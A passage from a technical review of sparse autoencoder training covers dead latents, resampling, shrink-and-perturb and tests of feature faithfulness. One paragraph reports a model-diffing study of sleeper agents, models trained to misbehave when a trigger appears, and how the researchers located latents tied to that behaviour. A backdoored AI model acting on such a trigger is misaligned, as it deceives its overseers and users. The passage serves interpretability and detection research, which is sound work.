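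Waiting until the shared bias b has learned most of the mean also helps. At γ = 20, a random redraw at the start leaves about 42% of latents dead-by-ReLU. Once b has reached 90% of the mean, the remaining offset is 2 and a redraw leaves about 2% dead. However, Simon and colleagues needed 2 million steps to reach that point, and centring avoids the wait.

A redraw could also adjust each latent's constant cᵢ to the data, as the January 2025 recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread does at the start of training. This would prevent latents from being dead because of the ReLU, but latents in a TopK SAE would still compete for the k active places.

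In Bricken and colleagues' tests, a random redraw did worse than resampling, perhaps because random decoder directions rarely match anything in the data. A large offset probably doesn't explain the difference, because they started b at a central point of the activations.

### Pointing at the input or at the error

Resampling from whole inputs still requires centring. Suppose b = 0 and the live latents reconstruct the three inputs from the earlier example, (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1), all as (10, 0). A latent that points at (10, 1) has the direction (0.995, 0.0995). Before the encoder is scaled down, its pre-activations are 10.05, 9.95 and 9.85, so it fires on every input.

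If b is (10, 0), the latent fires only on (10, 1), as it should. But its decoder direction still points almost entirely along the mean, which b already supplies. With a larger offset, the new latents also become more alike. If two inputs differ from the mean in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between them is about

γ² / (γ² + 1)

This is 0.45 at GPT-2's offset of 0.9 and 0.98 at γ = 8, where latents made from quite different inputs would have nearly the same decoder direction.

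The error on (10, 1) is (0, 1). A latent pointing in this direction has pre-activations of 1, 0 and −1, even without centring, and its decoder adds exactly what is missing. This works because the error is perpendicular to the mean. When real activations have a large offset, even a small component of the error along the mean can shift every pre-activation, so centring is still safer.

The error is also usually closer in direction to a missing feature than the input is. If an input contains 25 equally strong, orthogonal features, its cosine similarity with each is 1/√25 = 0.2. If the SAE reconstructs 21 of them perfectly, the error contains only the other four, and its cosine similarity with each of those is 1/√4 = 0.5.

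### Outliers and duplicates

A resampled latent starts as a copy of one example, so it may not become a general feature. The results of Bricken and colleagues suggest that many do become general. Resampling increased the number of latents in the higher-density group, almost all of which seemed interpretable. A latent that responded only to its original example would fire too rarely to belong to that group. But Bricken and colleagues did not track the resampled latents separately, so the share that became general features is unknown.

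Selecting examples with probability proportional to their squared loss can bias the new weights towards outliers. Suppose one activation vector is ten times as long as another and the SAE reconstructs both equally well relative to their length. The longer vector's squared error is then 100 times as large. If this error makes up most of the loss, the longer vector is about 10,000 times as likely to be selected.

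A few models have tokens with extremely long activation vectors. If 1 token in 10,000 had a vector ten times as long as the rest, these tokens would get half of the draws. A sample of 819,200 inputs would contain about 82 of them. With 1,000 dead latents, about 500 would get their new weights from those 82 inputs, or about six per input.

Latents made from the same input have identical encoder directions, decoder directions and constants. In a ReLU SAE they would be cloned units, and Joudaki and colleagues proved that gradient descent and Adam cannot separate such units. Random training batches don't separate them either, because all the copies see the same batch. Drawing inputs without replacement, or adding a little noise to each new direction, would prevent exact copies.

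Mendoza-Smith's rule favours outliers more strongly, because it always picks the input with the largest error in a batch of 256. Taken literally, the rule also gives the same example to every latent found dead in the same check. In Mendoza-Smith's memory-saving SAEs, this mostly doesn't produce exact copies, because each latent keeps only its own few dimensions of the error. In a standard SAE, the dead latents would stay identical unless a tie for last place in the top k separated them. Drawing inputs uniformly, as in Bangachev and colleagues' method, avoids the bias towards outliers but assigns more latents to inputs that the SAE already reconstructs well.

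One could measure these effects by saving the example used to resample each latent. If the latent's final decoder direction is still very close to that example and the latent fires on little else, it has probably not become a general feature.

### Loss spikes and the learning rate

Bricken and colleagues saw the loss jump after resampling, and training diverged if they resampled too often. Duplicate latents are one possible reason. In the example with an error of 0.3, six duplicates that each add 0.2 add 1.2 in total. This overshoots by 0.9 and raises the squared error from 0.09 to 0.81.

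New latents also fire far too often at first. If its bias is zero and the activations are centred, a new latent has a positive pre-activation on roughly half of all inputs. In a ReLU SAE, resampling 1,000 latents could make about 500 more latents weakly active on each input, until training makes them more selective. Practitioners have seen a large but brief rise in the number of active latents after resampling, which fits this explanation.

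Some of them cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value right after resampling, then raise it back over 1,000 steps. In informal tests on a one-layer language model, this improved the SAEs, but less than switching from a random redraw to Bricken and colleagues' procedure did.

Adam's update rule gives a reason to use the lower rate. If the reset sets the running averages to zero but leaves Adam's step count unchanged, a constant new gradient moves each weight by up to 6.6 times the learning rate per step, as in the earlier example of a long-inactive weight. Starting at a tenth of the normal learning rate reduces the largest step to about two thirds of that normal rate. Restarting the step count for the changed weights would also prevent the large steps, because Adam uses the count to correct averages that have only just started.

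Resetting the optimiser state probably matters little for a latent that has not fired for a long time. At the default settings, Adam's average of squared gradients falls to less than a hundred-thousandth of its old value after 12,500 steps without a gradient, but it is still at 37% after 1,000 steps. A reset is therefore more useful when checks for dead latents are frequent, or when the rule also replaces latents that fire occasionally.

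### Resampling compared with ghost gradients

Anthropic compared SAEs with the same number of live latents and found that ghost gradients did at least as well as resampling. If the numbers had differed, one method could have done better just by keeping more latents alive.

Google DeepMind found the original ghost gradients worse than resampling, but its rescaled version was about equal to resampling on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The team compared SAEs with similar numbers of active latents per input, replacing the language model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much of the model's performance remained.

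The bug that Anthropic later found in its ghost-gradient code may explain part of the disagreement. Google DeepMind also got better results with the original method when it deliberately began by treating all latents as dead. Anthropic's comparison may therefore have favoured a version of ghost gradients that did more than revive dead latents.

The better method also depended on which activations the SAE reconstructed. In a one-layer model, resampling did relatively better on the neurons of the MLP layer, while ghost gradients did relatively better on that layer's output. This surprised Google DeepMind because the output is just a linear transformation of the neurons plus a constant. They suspected that the training settings were not equally well tuned. Ghost gradients could also fail when the sparsity penalty was very weak, whereas resampling converged reliably. Neither comparison examined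 whether the revived latents were more faithful to the model.

### Ideas that SAE researchers could borrow

SAE resampling already includes a form of grace period. In Bricken and colleagues' schedule, a new latent has 25,000 steps before the next check, and it is resampled again only if it doesn't fire in the last 12,500. There is no check after step 100,000, so a latent that dies later is never resampled. Continual backpropagation tracks the age of each unit, but none of the three SAE methods does this for latents. Tracking age would allow more frequent checks without replacing latents that are still learning, though each reset could still disturb the loss.

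Utility scores are less promising. If decoder vectors have about the same norm, continual backpropagation's score is nearly proportional to a latent's average activation, so it penalises latents that fire rarely, just as a dormancy score does. ReDo's batch of 64 inputs would also be far too small to tell which latents are dead. In an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64, a latent of average density has a 61% chance of not firing on any of 64 random tokens.

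Self-normalised resets suit SAEs better, because the firing rates of healthy latents can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. None of the SAE methods above uses them, and SAEs would need a much smaller η than ordinary networks. The average latent in that SAE fires about 78,000 times in 10 million tokens. With η = 0.01, about 780 of the gaps between firings would be long enough to trigger a reset, even though the latent is healthy.

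With η = 10⁻⁹, false alarms would be very rare. The average latent would count as dead after about 2,600 tokens without firing, and one that normally fires on 1 token in 100,000 would count as dead after about 2 million. A histogram of past gaps can't be used to estimate such small probabilities, so one would have to estimate each latent's firing rate and calculate the limit from it. The method also needs a separate rule for latents that have never fired, because they have no past gaps to compare with. On uncentred activations, these may be most of the dead latents.

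## Shrinking and perturbing all the weights

Shrink-and-perturb multiplies every weight in the network by a factor below one and adds random noise, whereas resampling and ReDo replace only the weights of selected units. It has helped networks that continue training when new data arrive. It looks less promising for SAEs, because shrinking alone revives almost no latents and the noise disturbs live latents as much as dead ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, so the SAE figures below are calculated from the equations rather than measured.

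### The warm-start problem

A warm start, which means continuing from the old weights when new training data arrive, should save time. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can also make the network worse. They trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then on all of it. This warm-started network classified 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for a fresh network trained on all the data. Both networks fitted their training images equally well. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh.

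Their remedy changes the weights each time new data arrive:

θ ← κθ + ε

Here θ is all the weights, κ is the shrink factor, and ε is noise taken from a freshly initialised network and scaled down. In a test that added 1,000 training images at a time, κ = 0.6 with a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and took much less training.

Ash and Adams attribute the result to differences in gradient size. In a warm-started network, new images produce much larger gradients than familiar ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about every image, which raises the loss on familiar images and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by κ multiplies the outputs by κ^L, so the class with the highest score stays the same. Noise alone damaged what the network had learned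 and did not fully close the gap.

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that modern warm-started networks can generally still fit their training data but perform worse on new data. Shrink-and-perturb improved performance on new data for every dataset tested. An SAE may not have this problem, because it usually trains on a very large stream of activations and sees each one at most a few times, so it has less opportunity to overfit an early part of the data. When Ash and Adams applied shrink-and-perturb repeatedly to a classifier whose dataset never changed, the gain was modest. For an SAE on a fixed model, the main reason to try it would therefore be to revive dead latents.

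### Why only the noise can revive a latent

If the latents have no constants c, the pre-activations are p = W(x − b), and multiplying W by κ multiplies every pre-activation by κ. Negative values stay negative and the ranking doesn't change, so latents that are dead-by-ReLU or dead-by-TopK stay dead.

The dead latent from the earlier example has w = (−0.1, 0.5). With κ = 0.8, its weights become (−0.08, 0.4), and its pre-activations on (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1) are −0.4, −0.8 and −1.2. Adding noise of +0.06 to the first weight changes the pre-activations to 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, so the latent fires on the one input whose error it can reduce. Noise of +0.15 makes it fire on all three inputs, and negative noise on that weight moves the latent further from firing.

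In a space with many dimensions, a random noise vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. If a direction of length one shrinks to κ and the noise has length ν, the cosine similarity between the new direction and the old one is

κ / √(κ² + ν²)

With κ = 0.8 and ν = 0.6, this is 0.8. The table also shows the share of dead-by-ReLU latents that would revive in an untrained, uncentred SAE, calculated using the formula from Simon and colleagues with 100,000 test inputs, zero biases and γ = 8.

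| Setting | κ | ν | Cosine with the old direction | Dead-by-ReLU latents revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams | 0.6 | 0.01 | above 0.999 | 1% |
| *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), on fixed datasets | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 11% |
| Strong noise | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Complete random redraw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |

But the total number of dead latents would not fall in any of these cases, because the new directions are as random as the old ones. With strong noise, about 720 of 8,192 latents would revive and about 720 others would die. In a TopK SAE with k = 64, about 130 latents would start reaching the top k, displacing more than half of the roughly 240 that reached it before. Training makes the directions less random, so the numbers of revived and newly dead latents may differ in a trained SAE. Centring also removes the large shifts through which noise kills latents.

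Noise makes live latents less accurate even when it doesn't kill them. Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder both match a feature exactly, and strong noise is added to each independently. When the feature is present with strength 1, the latent now fires at 0.8 and adds 0.64 of the feature's direction, plus 0.48 of an unrelated one. The squared error on that feature rises from 0 to 0.36² + 0.48² = 0.36. Further training can correct this quickly for a common feature, but a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens gets few gradients to recover with.

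Adding noise only to dead latents would avoid this damage, but it would mean partly redrawing their weights at random. In Anthropic's original experiments, a full random redraw did worse than resampling.

### Biases, thresholds and decoder lengths

*Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how to shrink a ReLU network with biases without changing its answers. Each bias has to shrink by the product of the factors for its own layer and all earlier ones. In an SAE's encoder, the constants c must therefore shrink by the same factor as W. If a latent has wᵢ·(x − b) = 3 and cᵢ = −2.5, its pre-activation is 0.5. Shrinking only the weights to 0.8 of their size gives 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1, and the latent stops firing on that input.

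The shared bias b needs different treatment, because the encoder subtracts it from an input that does not shrink. If W, b and c all shrink by κ, the new pre-activation is

κ(pᵢ + (1 − κ) wᵢ·b)

The extra term puts back part of the shift that centring removed. If b equals the mean, the remaining offset is (1 − κ)γ. On AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, this offset is 3 for κ = 0.8 and 9 for κ = 0.4. At an offset of 9, about 32% of random encoder directions would be dead-by-ReLU, so leaving b unchanged is safer.

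A JumpReLU threshold has to shrink along with the encoder. If it stays at 1, a pre-activation that falls from 1.2 to 0.96 no longer passes it. If the code stores the logarithm of the threshold, multiplying that logarithm by 0.8 raises a threshold of 0.01 to 0.025, while the pre-activations fall.

Many SAEs rescale each decoder direction to length one after every step. This undoes the decoder's shrinking but not the change in direction from the noise. The encoder stays smaller, so with κ = 0.8 each latent contributes only 80% of what it did. Shrinking a classifier's outputs doesn't change its answer, which depends only on their order, but an SAE has to reproduce the activation vector at its actual size. The missing 20% also becomes part of the error that AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct, so some of them may start to duplicate live latents.

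### More selective methods

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* proposes L2 Init, which penalizes the squared distance between the current weights and their initial values. Shrink-and-perturb reduced plasticity loss on all five of the paper's sequences of image tasks, but L2 Init consistently performed better overall. Pulling the weights towards a new random draw at every step worked much worse than pulling them towards their initial values.

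In an SAE, the L2 Init penalty would give a dead latent its only gradient, which would gradually return the latent to its starting weights. This could revive a latent that died during training, although in a TopK SAE it would have to compete with trained latents. A latent that was dead from the start would only return to weights at which it was already dead. On uncentred AlphaFold3 activations, nearly all latents are dead from the start. The penalty also pulls useful latents away from what they have learned.

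Direction-aware shrinking (DASH) shrinks weights by different amounts. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski et al., 2026) describes it as keeping more of the weights tied to useful features and shrinking those that reflect memorised noise. Unequal shrinking could revive dead-by-TopK latents without added noise. If one latent's pre-activation is always 1.0 and its competitor's is always 0.9, shrinking only the first to 0.8 puts the second ahead. Unequal shrinking can't revive a dead-by-ReLU latent, though, if all of that latent's weights shrink by the same factor.

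Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change that makes a layer's weight vectors perpendicular and of length one:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

In this formula, each column of W holds the incoming weights of one unit. A short iterative procedure finds an approximate solution and adds less than 1% to training time. For image classifiers trained on 10% of the data and then on all of it, FIRE beat the other methods on two of three combinations of network and dataset, and DASH did best on the third. FIRE also beat carefully tuned shrink-and-perturb on a small language model whose training moved to a broader set of texts. Methods that reset individual units did poorly on the image tasks, which suggests that inactive units were not the main problem there.

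An SAE can't meet FIRE's condition, because it has more latents than its input space has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. FIRE's procedure would still run, but it would multiply every encoder direction by the same matrix, so two latents that had the same direction before would still have the same direction afterward. Perpendicular directions would also be the wrong goal if the model stores its features in superposition.

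Noise is more useful when new units start at zero. Mallik and colleagues enlarged small language models by shrinking the trained weights, padding them with zeros and adding noise. Shrink factors between 0.2 and 0.4 usually worked best. The padded units' outgoing weights start at zero, so without noise these units get no gradient. When a model grew from 32 million to 286 million parameters, its final loss was 2.76 without noise and 2.46 with the default amount. Even noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 lowered it to 2.50.

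That success doesn't carry over to ordinary dead latents. A unit whose weights are all zero is on the boundary between inactive and active, so a tiny disturbance is enough to make it fire. A dead latent can have pre-activations far below zero, so it needs much more noise. The better use in an SAE would be to widen the dictionary and add noise only to the new latents. In the language models, enlargement helped most reliably when it doubled the parameter count, and the advantage faded with longer training.

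### An SAE carried over to a changed model

Shrink-and-perturb was designed for changing data, and an SAE's data changes when researchers transfer it to a fine-tuned model, a later checkpoint or another layer. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) used this kind of transfer to study sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents on the original model and fine-tuned it in two ways, introducing the new data before the new model in one and after it in the other.

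Each latent keeps its index during fine-tuning, so Bricken and colleagues could compare its direction before and after. They looked for latents whose direction changed in the second step of both routes, with a cosine similarity below 0.7, and found 169 in the first experiment. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Some of the others had no clear meaning and reappeared in several experiments, so the researchers suspect that fine-tuning itself may produce them.

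Noise would make this comparison much harder. One round of strong noise lowers every latent's cosine similarity to 0.8 and a second round lowers it to 0.64, so almost all 256,000 latents would fall below the limit unless training restored them. A milder setting, with κ = 0.4 and ν = 0.1, would leave the similarity at 0.97 after one round but would revive fewer latents.

Dead latents can mislead in the opposite way, by looking like perfectly stable features. A latent that is silent throughout fine-tuning gets no gradient from the standard loss, so its cosine similarity to its original direction stays at 1. Comparisons between models should therefore exclude latents that are silent on both sets of activations.

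A change in the mean can also silence latents that worked before. If the mean moves by Δ while b stays the same, the pre-activation of latent i shifts by wᵢ·Δ on every input. This is a particular risk when moving between layers, because the offset can differ greatly within one model, as it does in ESM3. It makes sense to move b to the new geometric median before counting dead latents on the new activations. Resampling only the latents that are still dead leaves the live latents' weights intact.

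### An experiment that would decide the matter

*SynthSAEBench* would be a good place to test shrink-and-perturb, because its artificial data have known features. One could train an SAE until its dead share levels off, save it, and continue from the same checkpoint in five ways:

- ordinary training with no intervention
- shrinking alone
- shrinking with noise on every latent
- the same noise on dead latents only
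- resampling the dead latents from badly reconstructed inputs

Each version should get the same number of further samples and several random seeds, with b left unchanged. The test should include centred data and data with a large offset. It should also include SAEs with about 15 active latents per input, because *SynthSAEBench* suggests that these settle into poor solutions. Disturbing live latents might help these SAEs, even if it harms others.

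The main measure should be how well the final latents match the true features, alongside reconstruction error and the number of dead latents. Adding noise to every latent would be justified only if it worked better than both resampling and adding noise to dead latents alone. If shrinking alone improved the match without reviving any latents, the benefit would have to come from changes to the live ones.

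One could then change the directions of 1% of the true features to imitate a fine-tuned model, continue training each version on the new data, and train a freshly initialised SAE on the same data for comparison. If the fresh SAE matched the features no better after the same amount of training, there would be no warm-start problem to fix. Because the changed features are known, one could also count how many latents for unchanged features fall below a cosine similarity of 0.7.

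## Testing whether the recovered features are faithful

An SAE can keep nearly all its latents alive without learning directions that the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B with every decoder direction frozen at its random starting value. Only 0.5% of the latents were dead, compared with 0.1% in ordinary SAEs. Training could still change when each latent fired, but the direction it added to the reconstruction was arbitrary.

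Low reconstruction error also doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some up to 20,000 times as common as others, and gave each SAE the same number of latents. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Rare features contribute so little to the average error that an SAE can miss most of them and still reconstruct the activations well.

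More direct tests of faithfulness exist, but each can give a good score for the wrong reason. Dead latents distort several of them.

### Matching latents to known features

Only artificial data allow a direct comparison with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* builds its activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and scores an SAE in three ways:

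- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs.
- Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the closest match of at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.
- The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects.

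The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. Activating more latents per input raises recall and lowers precision, so a fair comparison has to hold sparsity fixed.

A low MCC may only mean that many latents are dead. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of 16,384 features. If 30% of latents are dead and still random, and the live ones average a similarity of 0.8, the MCC is about 0.6. Computing the MCC for the live latents alone shows whether their quality has changed too.

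Artificial data can also make the task too easy. Every feature in the benchmark is a direction, which may not be true of every concept in a real model, and the strength of the correlations is a guess. An SAE that fails on the benchmark will probably fail on a language model too, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on one.

### Agreement between random seeds

If SAEs find a model's real features, two SAEs that start from different random weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

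Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, and 30% between SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Agreement fell with wider SAEs and higher k, and rose with longer training. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others.

An unmatched latent is not necessarily an artefact. One such latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its firing well from a short description. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which seed-dependent latents contributed little to the reconstruction and clustered in subspaces that reappeared across seeds. Different SAEs may represent such a subspace with different axes.

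Agreement between SAEs does not prove that a latent is faithful. The latents in the ultralow-density cluster had the same encoder direction in SAEs with different seeds, but that direction had no apparent meaning. Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, shared one initial seed. The shared seed probably inflated the agreement that other researchers had found between layers.

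Dead latents can raise or lower the measured overlap between two SAEs. When the SAEs start from different weights, a dead latent in one rarely matches any latent in the other, so an SAE with 30% dead latents can share at most about 70% of its latents. Overlap is inflated when the SAEs start from the same weights, because dead latents whose weights never changed match perfectly. The comparison should therefore include only live latents.

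### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Splicing replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions while the language model runs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, measure the result as the loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstructions, and H₀ is the loss with the activations set to zero. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with the original activations.

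An SAE can score highly and still considerably damage the model's predictions. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.35 with reconstructions, the score is 0.95, but the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token has fallen by about 30%. Zeroing is also an easy baseline to beat when the mean activation is far from zero. An SAE whose latents are all dead still outputs its bias b, and if b equals the mean activation, this alone may recover much of the loss. Comparing the SAE's score with the score of the mean activation alone would show how much the latents add.

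Ghosh and colleagues showed that the test provides little information about individual latents. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to it in loss recovered, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Different dictionaries can evidently preserve the model's behaviour almost equally well.

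### Concepts and written descriptions

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. Karvonen and colleagues select the k latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a simple classifier on them. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single latent detects the concept. Simon and colleagues apply the same idea when they count biological concepts, requiring an F1 above 0.7.

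Another test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents changes one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for which language Parisians speak remains French.

Small differences on these tests may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE with different evaluation seeds. On the standard sparse probing test with k = 1, scores from two single runs had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. On sae-probes, a version with 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

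Automated interpretability scores use a language model to describe what activates a latent, then measure how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new text. These scores usually leave out dead latents because they have no activations to describe. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, excluded latents that fired on fewer than one token in a million.

Averaging description scores over live latents can favour an SAE with many dead ones. Suppose two SAEs have 8,192 latents each. In the first, 75% are dead and 90% of the live ones have good descriptions. In the second, none are dead and 60% have good descriptions. The first has the better average, but only about 1,840 well-described latents, compared with about 4,900 in the second. Reporting the total number of well-described latents avoids this problem, though very rare latents remain hard to score. If a latent fires once in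 a million tokens, finding 50 activating passages for a test takes about 50 million tokens.

### Random controls

A random control shows how high a score can be without the learning it is supposed to measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially on larger models, these SAEs scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs trained on the original models. On Pythia 6.9B, the interpretability scores overlapped across layers. In another control, they gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, and interpretability scores fell close to chance.

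A random network can preserve patterns that already exist in text, so an SAE may describe such a network correctly. A high score therefore can't establish that a latent reflects something the model learned, but the result doesn't show that SAEs on trained models are unfaithful. One measure, how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, did distinguish trained models from random ones. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was usually lower, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

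Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. Their "soft-frozen" decoder directions could move during training only if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

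This control is less random than it sounds, because a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The completely frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it did much worse on some tests. At an average of 160 active latents, it explained 58% of the variance and had RAVEL scores between 0.57 and 0.62. On sparse probing, however, it matched the trained SAE at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. Standard sparse probing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, though the more precise sae-probes might have distinguished the two SAEs.

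### Absorption

A latent that seems to detect a concept reliably can still miss obvious examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent fired on "short" instead and supplied the missing "starts with S" direction. They call this feature absorption. When they removed that direction from the second latent, the latent no longer significantly affected how the model spelled the word.

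Absorption occurs because it makes the code sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents give an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first train a linear classifier to recognise a word's first letter from the activations, and identify the latents that best detect the same letter. They then collect the words that the classifier gets right but on which none of those latents activate. Such a word counts as absorbed if another latent, whose direction partly matches the classifier's, has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling answer. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that are absorbed.

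"A Is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rate is probably too low, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The method also works only through layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

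A low absorption rate can also reflect too little training. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had better absorption scores than the one trained on 500 million tokens. Low absorption should therefore not count in favor of a remedy for dead latents if the resulting latents also poorly match the true features or the latents learned from other seeds.

### Unstable sets of latents

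If latents represent separate properties, describing an object in more detail should activate new latents and leave most of the old ones active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with 200 series of prompts that add as many as five adjectives to a noun, such as "yellow" to "shovel". They measured the share of the noun's original latents that were no longer active on the noun's own tokens.

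That share was typically between 20% and 60% and rose with the number of adjectives. Absorption could explain part of it, because a latent for a specific kind of object may replace a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which have less absorption, showed similar trends.

A lost latent isn't always an SAE error, because the language model may represent a noun differently in a new context. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model represented the property and then stopped representing it in the same form.

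TopK SAEs can't pass this test, because once k latents are active, a new one can only activate by displacing another. A bad SAE can also score well. A latent that fires on every input is never lost, so an SAE on uncentred activations with many always-on latents could look very stable. Dead latents don't affect the score.

### Whether dead latents do harm

A dead latent can do harm only by wasting computation and leaving the SAE with fewer usable latents. Whether having fewer usable latents matters depends on how many features the live ones have to represent.

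A sparse autoencoder with too few live latents may merge features. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and each has strength 1 when present. A is always present, and B is present half the time. A single latent that represents only A has an average squared error of 0.5. If its direction also includes half of B, the error falls to 0.25. Two live latents could represent both features exactly.

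*SynthSAEBench* has this shortage of latents by design, with four features for every latent. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most SAEs but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents combine features that occur together. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dead latents, though, because it varied the data rather than the number of live latents.

Simon and colleagues' results on the protein model ESM3 suggest that a shortage of live latents is only part of the problem. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents covered fewer biological concepts than a centred one with 2,048. If about 75% of the uncentred SAE's latents were dead, as in a similar run on the same layer, both SAEs had roughly 2,000 live latents. The difference in coverage would then come from the quality of the live latents, which a large offset can harm directly.

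If the dictionary is wider than the set of features, making every latent fire could split or duplicate features. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l. Such splitting may be useful, but the higher absorption in wider SAEs is harder to defend. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between seeds in wider SAEs.

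This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing SAEs of different widths, rather than SAEs with and without a remedy for dead latents. A direct test would train SAEs with 8,192 latents on artificial data with 4,096 features, using AuxK for half of the SAEs. At most half of the latents in each SAE could then have a feature of their own. If the F1 of the best latent for each feature is lower in the SAEs trained with AuxK, reviving the surplus latents does harm.

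SAEs for language models probably have too few latents more often than too many, since *SynthSAEBench* assumes that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. In small networks such as DuPlessie's Ms. Pacman agents, some dead latents may be surplus. But an SAE with enough latents doesn't necessarily use them well, since SAEs missed rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

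A latent that fires very often after revival is not necessarily a failure. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) studied latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Many came in pairs with opposite directions. When Sun and Stolfo removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and retrained the SAE, far fewer dense latents appeared, so the original ones were not just noise from training. Some tracked a token's position or part of speech, and others affected how certain the model was about the next token. However, an offset in the activations could also produce an always-on latent, so one should centre the activations before concluding that such a latent represents a feature.

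### Evidence for each remedy

The table shows which tests have compared SAEs with and without each remedy, or with two versions of the remedy. A dash means no result is known, though one may exist.

| Remedy | Known features | Agreement between seeds | Splicing | Concepts and interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centring | Cosine similarity 0.38 → 0.97 | — | — | 73 → 127 of 187 concepts on ESM3 |
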